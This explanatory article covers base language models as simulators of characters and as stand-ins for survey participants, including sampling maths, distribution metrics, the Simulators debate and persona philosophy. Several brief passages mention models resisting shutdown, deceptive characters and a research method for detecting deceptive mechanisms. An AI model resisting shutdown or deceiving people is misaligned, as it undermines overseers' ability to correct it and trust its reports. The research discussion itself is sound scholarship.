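# Base language models as simulators of characters and as research participants

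## Base models, assistants and simulated answers

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers make one by training a neural network on an enormous body of writing, most of it by humans, including books, news, computer code and arguments on web forums. A model with only this training is called a base model. It can continue a speech in the manner of the politician who began it, or a forum thread in the manner of each person in the thread. Researchers use this ability to question characters that a model writes as if those characters were people taking part in a study. These simulated participants have stood in for electorates, subjects of psychology experiments, and people who have died. Researchers disagree about how much the answers reveal about anyone real, and much of the disagreement depends on which kind of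 model produced the answers and how the researcher obtained them.

### Predicting and sampling

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In training, the network takes the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the words "On election day I voted for" occur many times in the training text, followed by candidate A in 60 per cent of cases and candidate B in 40. A network that gives A a probability of 0.99 and B 0.01 has a very small penalty when A follows and a large one when B follows, for an average of about 1.85 (using natural logarithms). A network that gives A 0.6 and B 0.4 has an average penalty of about 0.67, the lowest possible.

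Next-token training therefore favours a model that matches the frequencies in its training text, including those of minority answers. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) rely on this property to make the case for using base models as simulated people. They argue that, with enough data and complete training, the model's distribution approaches that of the humans who wrote the corpus. This is an idealised limit, and the people who wrote the corpus are not a random sample of any population a pollster would want to survey.

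To produce text, the model also needs a rule for picking one token. The usual rule is to draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, add the token to the text, and repeat. Two runs from the same opening part ways at the first draw that differs, and from then on each run continues its own text. A setting called temperature, written T, controls how adventurous the draws are. The network first gives each token v a score z(v), and the probability of drawing v is

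$$P(v)=\frac{\exp(z(v)/T)}{\sum_w \exp(z(w)/T)}$$

At T = 1 the draws follow the probabilities that the model learned. Take three possible answers with learned probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At T = 0.5 they become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at T = 2 roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Temperature changes the gaps between the probabilities but not their order. As T falls to 0, the most probable answer is drawn every time, so a thousand simulated voters drawn at temperature 0 from the election example would all vote for A.

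### What happens to a bare question

A base model continues a question as if it were the start of a document, and many documents that begin with a question do not answer it. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, the base model GPT-3 might instead explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it continues the request as if it were "text on a random webpage".

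In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that normally marks it as a user's message. The model closed a quotation mark and some brackets, then wrote the technical metadata of a Jupyter notebook, including the Python version number, instead of a poem. Jupyter notebooks are a file format that programmers use, and the sentence could have been a string inside one. Claude Opus 4.6 is not a base model, but Marks and colleagues report that models like it write much as base models do when they are outside the chat format.

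Conditioning corrects this behaviour. It means changing the preceding text so that different continuations become probable. If the question appears in a transcript of a conversation with a helpful assistant, a helpful reply becomes the most likely continuation. Marks and colleagues describe an early method that placed fourteen such conversations before the user's request, which was enough to make a base model act as a rudimentary assistant.

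Post-training builds the same tendency into the network. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes how the company did this to GPT-3. Paid labellers wrote examples of good replies and ranked the model's own attempts, a second network learned to predict the rankings, and further training pushed GPT-3 towards replies that the second network scored highly. This took less than 2 per cent of the computing power and data of the original training. The resulting model answers users as the assistant character. Next-token training rewards a model for giving an answer a 40 per cent probability when 40 per cent of the text gives that answer. Training on preferences instead rewards the reply that raters like best, and does not reward the model for preserving the spread of opinion in the original text.

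The label "base" is not always reliable. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave several base models 500 mathematics problems with no surrounding format, and had another model judge whether each output tried to answer the problem or only continued the text. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, and Liu and colleagues call it a nearly pure base model. The Qwen2.5 base models answered every time, possibly because their developers had mixed question-and-answer text into the original training data. A researcher who chooses such a model to avoid an assistant's habits may get some of them anyway.

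### Two ways to get a survey answer

A researcher can get a simulated population's answers to a multiple-choice question by running the model several hundred times and counting the answers, or by reading the model's probabilities directly. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the standard procedure for the second method. The prompt gives the question, lists the options as A, B and so on, and ends with "Answer:". The researcher looks up the probability of each letter as the next token and rescales these probabilities so that they add up to one. If A has a probability of 0.24 and B has 0.06, the recorded answer is 80 per cent A and 20 per cent B. The rescaling discards the remaining 0.70, which the model assigned to continuations that were not answers.

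Counting a model's choices and averaging the probabilities it assigns to them give the same result in the long run, even when the model writes a few words before choosing. Sun and Zhang (2025) prove this in *From Model Choice to Model Belief* for sampling at temperature 1 from the full vocabulary. Once a run reaches the token that determines the choice, the chance that it ends in a given choice is exactly the (rescaled) probability of that choice at that token. Averaging those probabilities over many runs must therefore give the same result as counting the choices, but it needs fewer runs for the same precision because it removes the randomness of the final draw.

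Sun and Zhang had GPT-4o, a post-trained model, choose between two brands of nappies at sixteen different prices, a thousand times at each price. Counting the model's choices would have needed about 24 times as many runs as reading its probabilities to estimate market shares equally well. With the newer GPT-5.2, counting would have needed about six times as many runs to estimate sensitivity to price. They judged the estimates against the model's own choices rather than those of real shoppers, so the result shows how many runs it takes to measure a model, but not how accurate the model is about people.

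Reading answers from token probabilities can also mislead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put 25 questions from a United States census survey to 43 models, base and post-trained, and found that all of them leaned towards or away from the letter A regardless of what it stood for. An assistant's first token may also be "Sure" or the start of a refusal. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the most likely first letter with the answer the model went on to write. On opinion questions the two differed in 66 per cent of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and in 13 per cent for the largest. Those models are old, and the trend suggests that the problem shrinks with size, but the results are a reason to check that the first letter matches the written answer.

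Many studies of assistants therefore ask the model to state percentages in its reply. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, a collection of twenty human datasets for testing simulations, read token probabilities from base models but asked post-trained models to state what share of a group would pick each option. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight methods over 32 million simulated answers, all from post-trained models. Stated percentages came closest to the human distributions. But an assistant that writes "option B: 70 per cent" is forecasting a population's answers rather than answering as a simulated participant. A good score on that task shows that the model has knowledge about people, but not that it can stand in for them.

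### Why the mean is not enough

However researchers obtain simulated answers, they then need to compare them with human ones, and comparing only the averages can be completely misleading. If half the humans answer 1 on a five-point scale and half answer 5, while every simulated participant answers 3, both groups average 3 even though no simulated answer matches a human one.

| Share giving each answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
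|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Simulated participants | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Absolute difference | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The means agree perfectly, yet the simulation has turned a country split down the middle into one of unanimous moderates. The total variation distance catches this. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in shares:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |P_i-Q_i|$$

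Here that is half the sum of 0.5, 1 and 0.5, which is 1, the largest value possible. This number is the smallest share of simulated participants who would have to change their answers for the two populations to match, which in this example is all of them.

Hu and colleagues turn the distance into a score by comparing it with blind guessing, which gives every option an equal share. A simulation scores 100 if it matches the humans and 0 if it does only as well as guessing. In the example, an equal spread over the five answers is at a distance of 0.6 from the humans. On this question alone, the unanimous moderates would score 100 × (1 − 1/0.6), or about −67, even though their mean is exactly right.

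Total variation ignores the order of the options. If all the humans answered 5, a simulation that always answered 4 would be as far away as one that always answered 1. Ahnert and colleagues therefore use total variation for votes but the Wasserstein distance for five-point scales. The Wasserstein distance is the average number of steps along the scale that the answers would have to move, which is two in the worked example. Kullback–Leibler divergence, which next-token training minimises, would be infinite in the same example. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) gives this lack of an upper limit as one reason to prefer total variation.

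The worked example exaggerates a common failure. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) summarises earlier studies as finding that simulated answers have plausible averages but far too little variation. Post-training can cause this by itself, and *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) isolates the effect by having models pick a whole number from a range of thirty. For gemma-3-4b, a small Google model, the base version's answers were 0.135 away from an even spread. The post-trained version's were 0.966 away, where the maximum is 0.967, so practically every simulated participant would pick the same number. In all fifteen pairs of models compared, the post-trained version was further from an even spread, though sometimes only slightly.

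A base model's answers can vary widely without matching how people's answers vary. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over all orders of the options to remove the models' bias toward particular option letters, the base models' answers were close to uniform on every census question. These included a question on whether the respondent had given birth in the past year, to which most people answer no. The prompts contained no description of a respondent, which may explain much of this uniformity.

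Raising the temperature does little to widen a collapsed spread of answers. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) reports hardly any change in the averages or the spread across whole samples generated with GPT, Gemini and Grok at temperatures of 0.2, 0.5 and 1. This may be because an option with a probability of 0.999 at temperature 1 is chosen in nearly every draw at that temperature and at every lower one. A high enough temperature does spread the answers, but *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that higher settings also produce more invalid ones. Temperature also can't correct which answers are more likely than others, because it preserves the order of the options. If the simulated moderates rank 3 first and the other four answers equal, the most that any temperature can achieve is an even spread, which is still 0.6 away from the humans. *LLM Social Simulations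 Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) suggests choosing the temperature that minimises total variation, which is sensible but requires the human answers that the simulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

Two lines of work on language models took shape in 2022. One came from people thinking about AI alignment, who wanted to explain what a language model is. Among them was the pseudonymous writer janus, whose essay *Simulators* described a base model as a system that produces many characters without being any one of them. The other came from researchers who wanted a cheaper way to study people. The political scientist Lisa Argyle and her colleagues, for example, gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real survey respondents and treated its answers as a sample of the population. Kang and colleagues now draw on both. They adopt the first group's idea that a model contains a mixture of speakers,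 and they use those speakers as participants, as the second group did.

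## The claim that a language model simulates characters

When GPT-3 was new, people usually spoke of it as the author of its text, saying that it had answered a question wrongly or written a blog post in favour of something. In *Simulators* (September 2022), janus compares this to blaming the laws of physics when a student fails an exam. The laws govern the movement of every student's pen, whether the student passes or fails, but knowledge of the course belongs to the students.

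In janus's terms, a language model is a simulator. The term applies to any model that learns to predict its data and can then generate a sequence, with each prediction becoming part of the next input. The data may be text, images or the states of a game. Anything the running model depicts, such as a storm in a story, is a simulacrum, but the simulacra that matter for research on people are characters. Several characters with incompatible goals can appear in the same text, and all of them can disappear when the scene changes, while the model stays the same.

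This distinction affects how to interpret a test result. When GPT-3 answers a prompt incorrectly, it may be simulating a character who doesn't know the answer, and another prompt may get it to simulate one who does. According to janus, this explains why researchers kept finding that GPT-3 could do things it had earlier failed to do.

### Simulators and older types of AI

Earlier writers on advanced AI, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, sorted possible systems by what their makers would design them to do. janus compares the simulator with four of these types.

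| Type | What its makers optimise it to do |
|---|---|
| Agent | Take open-ended actions that further an objective, as AlphaGo does to win at Go |
| Oracle | Give true answers to questions |
| Genie | Produce the result that a command asks for, and wait for the next command |
| Tool | Perform one specific task on request, as Google Maps does |
| Simulator | Produce realistic continuations of its data |

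A base model can behave like any of the first four, depending on the text it is given. After a list of correctly answered questions, it tends to answer the next one correctly, as an oracle would. After the first half of a conspiracy theorist's post, it tends to write the second half, because training rewards likely continuations whether or not they are true.

The closest existing idea is behaviour cloning, in which a network learns a skill by copying recordings of someone who has it. janus finds this too narrow because behaviour cloning suggests a single demonstrator, whereas a base model learns from a vast number of writers. Also, most of the prompts it continues sensibly never appeared in its training text.

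### Why a character's goals are not the model's

A model can write a character who has a goal without having that goal itself. janus generalizes this as the prediction orthogonality thesis, which holds that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals and any level of skill, up to the limit of the model's own ability. For example, a model has to predict a weak chess player's blunders to predict that player's moves accurately.

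The main support for the thesis comes from how next-token training works. The network predicts a token of a document that already exists, receives a penalty, and moves on to the document's next token whatever it predicted, so it can't reduce its penalties by steering the document towards some outcome. AlphaGo, by contrast, learned from games in which its moves determined the positions it then had to play. Because next-token training doesn't reward a base model for steering a text towards an outcome, the model can write a villain's plan for taking over the world and, a paragraph later, the mistake that ruins it.

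The writer Gwern says that people who use GPT for long enough start to see it as an agent that only cares about playing roles. janus replies that such an agent ought to make text easier to predict and resist being shut down, since both would serve its goal. There is no reason to expect next-token training to produce either behavior.

The thesis assumes, as janus states, that training produces a network whose objective is prediction. A network could predict well while having some other objective. Training is also less short-sighted than the argument implies. It shapes the computation at each token partly to improve later predictions, because the network can reuse that computation when it makes them. The network still cannot influence the document. Post-training, by contrast, often scores text that the model itself has written. The argument therefore covers base models, and leaves open whether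 an assistant acquires goals during post-training.

### Evidence that models infer their authors

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, reached a similar position from research on language processing. Andreas claims that a model predicting text sometimes infers, roughly and in part, the beliefs, desires and intentions of the text's author, and that these inferences control what the model writes next.

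Andreas used an artificial encyclopedia to illustrate how a language model can write as someone with a consistent view even though the model as a whole has no consistent view. A third of the encyclopedia's authors believe one set of statements, A, another third believe a different set, B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article lists ten statements that its author believes, without identifying the author. Andreas trained a small network to predict the text of 10,000 such articles and then had it write its own. Of these, 31 per cent fitted an A author, 33 per cent a B author, and 36 per cent only an author who believed everything. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal activity with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas started the network with the average activity for A articles,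 it wrote as an A author 89 per cent of the time.

Real authors are harder to infer, but Andreas describes a similar result from 2017. Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without showing it the star ratings. One unit in the network came to track whether the reviewer was pleased, and it predicted whether a rating was positive or negative with 92 per cent accuracy. When the researchers forced the unit to its highest or lowest value, the network wrote favourable or hostile reviews. Both networks were trained only to predict the next token. The experiments are better evidence than convincing text alone, because changing the inferred author changed the text. However, a reviewer's opinion of a product is far simpler than their politics.

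Changing the prompt can also change the author that a model infers. Andreas cites tests of models that predate chat assistants, on questions whose most common answer on the internet is false. After a generic list of questions and answers, about 38 per cent of the models' answers were true. After a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", 58 per cent were true, and after one full of conspiracy theories, fewer than 20 per cent were. None of the prompts contained information about the test questions, so the models evidently had some knowledge that appeared in their answers only when the speaker seemed likely to have it.

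### The argument and its weak points

The reasoning that janus and Andreas share has four steps:

1. People with beliefs and aims write the text that models learn from.
2. Predicting this text well requires inferring those beliefs and aims.
3. Training pushes models towards good prediction.
4. Trained models therefore represent speakers, and enact them when they generate text.

Some training text doesn't fit step 1. Machines wrote part of it, and predicting the year in a timestamp depends more on facts about the world than on facts about an author. These exceptions do little to weaken the argument, which requires only a large amount of text by people with fairly consistent views.

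Step 2 is more vulnerable, because a model can lower its loss considerably by learning shallow regularities. janus quotes imitation Shakespeare from a 2015 network that predicted one letter at a time. The speakers have suitable names and a clown says "sir", but the sentences make no sense. Style is evidently easier to learn than beliefs. The reply is that shallow regularities only help up to a point. Andreas imagines a text that begins by offering the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone has written this, so a model has to infer what else the writer would believe to continue it plausibly. This is a good account of what an excellent predictor needs, but it doesn't show that any particular model has it. A simulated voter could have a party member's vocabulary but only some of the member's opinions.

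Step 3 describes what training pushes a model towards, but real training stops well short of perfect prediction. Andreas points out that models trained on unlabelled data often learn the wrong hidden causes. A network also does a fixed amount of computation for each token, while working out what a person would do to reach a goal can take an open-ended search. Letting the model write out intermediate steps helps. An early post-trained version of GPT-3 produced a narrator who had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, though their mother always made it for them in childhood. Newer models rarely make such obvious mistakes, but the example shows that a model can write fluent first-person text without simulating a coherent person.

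The most serious dispute is over step 4. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argues in the comments on *Simulators* that its core thesis is wrong, drawing on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The essay's example is a list, probably somewhere on the internet, in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the two primes. The list's author could start with the primes and multiply them, but a model that reads the product first has to factor it to predict the primes, which is much harder. Predicting a text can therefore take abilities that its author never needed, and the model's thinking need not resemble the author's.

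Habryka adds that even humans don't play a part by simulating it. Actors think about the period a film is set in and notice which scenes will be hard. They may solve a problem with their own knowledge, then look for a way the character could have thought of the solution. A network differs from a human far more than an actor differs from a role, so Habryka expects it to predict people largely without simulating anyone. Habryka thinks the word "simulator" has misled people into confident mistakes, such as ruling out situational awareness in base models or predicting that language models could never outperform humans.

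Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, defends a narrower claim in the same discussion. He argues that one can predict what a base model will write by working out what real-world process most likely produced the text so far, and what that process would produce next. Shah grants that this fails for factoring large numbers, doesn't hold for post-trained models, and describes the model's output without explaining its workings. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, says the simulation happens through the repeated sampling of tokens, with the text as the state of the simulated world and the network supplying the rule for changing it.

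Habryka objected that almost any system that runs step by step would then count as a simulator, including AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo. Steiner answered that AlphaZero, given the first twenty moves of a game by Magnus Carlsen, would not continue like Carlsen. Its training pushes it towards winning moves whoever made the earlier ones, whereas a base model's training pushes it to continue in the manner of the text before it. Simulated participants depend on this difference in behaviour. But Habryka is right about the models' internal workings. A model that writes convincingly as a frightened patient may do so by a process that has nothing in common with fear, in which case studying that process would not be a way to study frightened people.

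janus also denies that human ability caps a model trained on human text, although one of the essay's examples was wrong. It was the Decision Transformer, a network that had supposedly learned expert play from random play. A researcher who had tested this replied that, with random data, the network reached only 4 per cent of its performance with expert data. janus accepted the correction. Yudkowsky's list of primes makes the same point without that example.

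### Role play

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) use the simulator view to propose a way of talking about chatbots. When a base model continues the assistant's part in a dialogue, it behaves more like an improviser than an actor with a script, because it hasn't settled on one character in advance and each line rules some characters out. Observers can use ordinary words such as "believes" and "wants" for the character without applying them to the model. They conclude that "it is role-play all the way down", meaning that the model has no true voice with an agenda beneath the characters.

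Dung and Thormann (2026) place the role-play view between two others. Some philosophers attribute beliefs and desires to language models, while others think these terms should not be used to describe them. On the role-play view, an observer can explain a reply by what the character wants while denying that the model wants anything.

The approach also suggests a way to test why a model said something false. Suppose a model's training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and it names France as the champions. Shanahan and colleagues describe it as playing a well-informed, honest person from 2018. If an observer regenerates the reply many times, this character should keep naming France, while a model that is making things up should give varied answers. A deceptive character may also be consistent, so detecting one requires comparing its answers to people who know different things. The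 test works best on base models, because post-training can narrow a model's answers so much that an assistant might consistently repeat something it made up.

Shanahan and colleagues write mainly about base models, and they doubt whether the distinction between simulator and simulacrum still applies after post-training. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulators* points out that assistants still get most of their knowledge from a base model, but this doesn't settle whether the assistant remains one role among many.

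### Three accounts of a persona

Suppose a model continues a widow's diary and writes that she can't bear to sell her husband's boat. *Fictionalism about Personas*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes three accounts of what has happened. According to realism, the model has the widow's mental states. According to simulationism, it simulates her. According to fictionalism, it has generated a fictional character who has those states only in the story.

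The paper defends fictionalism about the assistant. It objects that realism can't explain how training would give a model the persona's mental states. Next-token training rewards a model for predicting what a widow would write, and it isn't obvious why this should require grief. But some realists think that having a mind takes less than this objection assumes. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) builds on interpretationism, which is associated with the philosopher Daniel Dennett and holds that a thing has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it is a good way to make sense of its behaviour. This paper attributes minds to the characters, each lasting through a conversation, whereas another kind of realism attributes the widow's grief to the model. The disagreement between this paper and fictionalists is then about whether the right pattern of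 behaviour is enough for a mind, which no experiment on a language model can settle by itself.

Other realists look for something more stable than a single conversation. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) proposes that some personas correspond to stable regions in a model's internal activity, each with a lasting profile of beliefs and values. The leading candidates are the assistant and an "evil" persona. Many other characters would not qualify, because the model adopts no lasting profile when it plays them. On this account, the widow might be only a passage of text, even if the assistant were more than that.

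In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers says that a system has a "quasi-belief" if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something that believes a claim, whether or not it has a real belief. Chalmers attributes quasi-beliefs to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model, which countless users share, or to a particular machine, since different machines may produce successive replies. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* explains this with Chalmers's comparison to an Amazon shopping cart, which remains the same cart although computers around the world maintain it. For research, this suggests counting each conversation as a participant, although a thousand such participants still share one network and its errors.

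Simulationism has a different problem. A weather model simulates a storm because parts of the program stand for pressure and wind. If the widow never existed, it is unclear what the language model is simulating, or which of its parts would stand for her grief. The unit that tracked reviewers' attitudes shows that a network can represent something about a speaker. But novelists also keep track of their characters' feelings, so this evidence fits fictionalism equally well.

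An earlier version of fictionalism was about the meaning of a chatbot's words. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) starts from theories on which a chatbot's output is literally meaningless, because no one intends to communicate by it. On this view, users can still learn from the output by joining in a make-believe in which the chatbot is a speaker. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) objects that this misses the difference between an advanced chatbot and a calculator, since people could also pretend that a calculator speaks. The objection is weaker against fictionalism about personas, because a calculator's output doesn't portray characters.

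According to *the void* (2025), by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, developers created the assistant character rather carelessly. They asked base models to continue dialogues with a helpful AI before any such AI existed, and specified very little about its character, so the models had to fill in the rest, partly from what people had written about language models. Unlike a simulated John F. Kennedy, which can misrepresent the real man, the assistant has no original. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* discusses whether this leaves any difference between the model's idea of the assistant and the assistant itself.

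In the discussion of *the void*, nostalgebraist proposes that developers write a full character instead of a short list of virtues. One reader doubts that a model takes on exactly the character its developers describe, because assistants say they wouldn't resist shutdown but models sometimes do. The same reader suggests training a model to be consistent with everything Abraham Lincoln wrote. If the Lincoln model lacked the assistant's oddities, thin characterisation would be a likely cause of them.

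*Fictionalism about Personas* recommends separating the properties of a model from those of its characters, whichever account is right. Andreas gives a simple example from the same post-trained version of GPT-3 that produced the grilled-cheese story. A character called Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt made Pat a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expects them to fall at the same rate. When the prompt made Pat someone who had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expects the ball to land first, and added that this is incorrect because there is no air resistance. A researcher who recorded only Pat's prediction might wrongly conclude from Pat's mistake that the model didn't know the physics.

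## How a text selects a character

Changing one detail of Pat's background was enough to change what Pat expected to see in the vacuum chamber. Kang and colleagues describe this kind of effect with a formula:

$$p(u\mid c)=\int p(u\mid c,z)\,p(z\mid c)\,dz$$

Here c is the context (the text so far), u is the next utterance, such as a reply in an interview, and z is the speaker's hidden state, which includes their beliefs, emotions and goals. Training text records what people wrote but not the state they were in, so a model can only infer z. p(z | c) is the probability that the speaker is in state z given the text so far, and p(u | c, z) is the probability that a speaker in that state would say u next. The integral averages p(u | c, z) over all possible states, weighting each state by p(z | c).

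Suppose only two types of author could have written a text. Type A makes up 70 per cent of the possible authors and agrees with a statement 20 per cent of the time. Type B makes up 30 per cent and agrees 90 per cent of the time. A good predictor should then give agreement a probability of 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41, although neither type agrees 41 per cent of the time.

If the text gains a line that a B author is four times as likely to write as an A author, then by Bayes' rule the odds of B to A go from 3:7 to 12:7. The probability of B rises to 12/19, or about 63 per cent, and the probability of agreement rises to about 64 per cent. A second, independent line of the same strength would raise these probabilities to about 87 and 81 per cent. The text selects a character only gradually, and type A never becomes impossible.

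The speaker's own reply also counts as evidence once it is in the text. In the original example, the probability of B rises from 30 to 66 per cent if the speaker agrees and falls to 5 per cent if the speaker disagrees. When the prompt is vague, the first few random draws therefore strongly influence which character is chosen, and later replies tend to fit them.

### Whether models infer speakers this way

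The formula follows from the rules of probability and holds for human writing regardless of how language models work. It doesn't establish that a model estimates who is speaking and predicts accordingly. The small network that Andreas trained on an artificial encyclopedia did this, but the encyclopedia had only three types of author.

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on a larger, post-trained model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They showed it up to 128 examples of an assistant answering as a particular persona, such as a narcissist or someone who believes life has no meaning. Each example asked whether the assistant would say a given statement. They then measured the probability that the model gave to the persona's answer on a new question.

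If the model updated ideally, equally informative examples would each add the same amount to the logarithm of the odds. The probability of the persona's answer would hardly move at first, then climb steeply and level off. Bigelow and colleagues found this S-shaped curve, but later examples added less than earlier ones. The total effect of N examples on the log odds grew in proportion to N^(1−α) instead of N. If α were 0.5, sixteen examples would have only four times the effect of one. With this correction, their fitted equation's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's answers in conditions left out of the fitting. The mixture formula is therefore a good approximation for these personas, though each similar detail added to a prompt may have less effect than the last.

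*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) provides weaker evidence. It measured how well an assistant model predicts text written in three different roles. Without the prompt that had set up the role, the model gave the opening tokens much lower probabilities than with it, but the gap shrank over the next several dozen tokens. The model may have been inferring who was speaking, but the same pattern would appear if it were only picking up the role's vocabulary.

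Nobody can yet check whether a large model updates by exactly the right amount. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) points out that this would require knowing the probability the model assigns to each persona before it receives any evidence.

Kang and colleagues argue that post-training largely stops the context from determining the speaker's personality, although the context can still change an assistant's goals. This claim looks too strong given the Llama results, where enough examples did get a post-trained model to answer as a narcissist. However, each of those answers was a single "Yes" or "No", and the assistant's personality could still show in longer answers.

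### Twenty questions

A model doesn't choose a speaker and hold on to it, though the formula could be read as first drawing a speaker and then drawing what that speaker says. Shanahan and colleagues explain why with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions.

In a game of twenty questions, a chatbot told to think of an object makes up answers that fit its earlier ones, instead of picking an object at the start as a person would. Each answer rules out some objects. Shanahan and colleagues describe those that still fit as being in superposition, a term from quantum physics that here means only a probability distribution. If the player gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot names one that fits. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also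 fits, which it couldn't do if it had settled on one at the start.

A simulated character's details stay undecided until the text establishes them. If a nurse hasn't mentioned where she grew up, she has no home town yet, and the model assigns a probability to each possible town.

*Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) explains why a model can't retain a random choice that it hasn't output. The text so far and the network's fixed weights determine everything the model computes, and randomness enters only when the system draws a token. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a way to demonstrate this. The researcher asks a model to choose a secret number between 1 and 10, runs the conversation at temperature 0, and raises the temperature only for the final answer. Every run is identical until then, so any difference between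 the final numbers must arise in the final answer. Getting the same number every time wouldn't show that the model had chosen it earlier, because post-training can make one number far more probable than the rest.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, tested four post-trained models from the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 families as hosts of the word-guessing game. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked the model for its secret word, and in each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate that fitted the letters so far. A model passed if it answered yes to the word it had named and no to the rest. The models passed in 2 to 12 per cent of games, and in 82 to 98 per cent when they could keep their private reasoning from turn to turn.

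In another test, the models played patients with an undisclosed illness. Without private notes, they passed in 2 to 26 per cent of runs. A medical student practising on such a patient may be trying to diagnose an illness the model has never settled on. Keeping the private reasoning helped less reliably here, and one model still passed in only 16 per cent of runs.

The game thus shows that a model can't keep a random choice that it hasn't written anywhere. Shanahan and colleagues mention that a hidden monologue would solve the problem. The game doesn't show that models never settle on anything before writing it. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) cites evidence that Claude, an assistant, plans the rhyming word of a line of poetry before completing it. This planning is compatible with the argument about unspoken choices, because the plan can follow from the text already written.

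Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether a network explicitly represents the characters that are still possible, and in practice a model may track them poorly. Kocakir and Ugurdag studied this with Bulls and Cows, a game in which a player guesses a five-digit number and the host reports how many digits are correct and how many of those are in the right place. They simulated a host with no secret number. At each guess, this host picked a random number that fitted all the earlier answers and replied as if it were the secret. The player needed 5.92 guesses on average, the same as against an honest host, so nobody could tell the two hosts apart by their games.

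ChatGPT Voice, an assistant, did much worse. It contradicted itself in all five games, first doing so between the fourth and seventh guess. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number, but when the player guessed 73685, it said that was wrong. Five games are too few for a reliable failure rate, but they show that superposition is an ideal that real models can fall short of. A model simulating a research participant may likewise make the mistake of giving a set of answers that no single person would give.

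### What a list of traits leaves open

Many people fit the description "a 45-year-old nurse from Ohio who votes Republican". Given that description, a model might produce a churchgoing mother of three in one run and an atheist without children in the next. Kang and colleagues say that this variation isn't an error by the model. A few traits leave most of a person unspecified, so the two runs have in effect described two different nurses, and it would be more worrying if every run produced the same one.

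To continue questioning the churchgoing nurse, the researcher has to keep her earlier answers in the context, because neither the original description nor the network activity it produces contains anything about church. A researcher who puts each question to a fresh copy of the description is questioning a new nurse each time.

In the example of A and B authors, suppose a survey has two statements. A authors agree with each 20 per cent of the time and B authors 90 per cent, and the two answers are independent within each group. In the real population, 0.7 × 0.2² + 0.3 × 0.9², or about 27 per cent, agree with both. If the researcher asks about each statement in a separate run, only 0.41², or about 17 per cent, of the simulated participants agree with both. Agreement with each statement is still a correct 41 per cent, so the error appears only in the relationship between the answers. Leaving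 the first answer in the context when asking for the second restores the 27 per cent.

Researchers can also specify more of the person in advance with a backstory. But even a detailed profile may not determine how someone's behaviour changes with the situation. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, cite personality research which finds that most variation in trait-related behaviour occurs within the same person, from one moment to the next. They give the example of a resident who ignores a flood warning from the city but leaves at once when a neighbour knocks. A profile with the words "distrusts authorities" would suggest that no warning can work. The model has to fill in what the profile leaves out, and it does so in a way that fits anyone with that profile.

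Harry and Feng prove, under two assumptions, that no simulation built on fixed profiles can reproduce what is specific to one person's responses to situations, however detailed the profile or large the model. This seems too pessimistic as practical advice. If the resident's life story described a neighbour pulling her out of an earlier flood, a model could use this to predict both reactions, though few profiles contain the episode relevant to a new situation.

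### The character and the implied author

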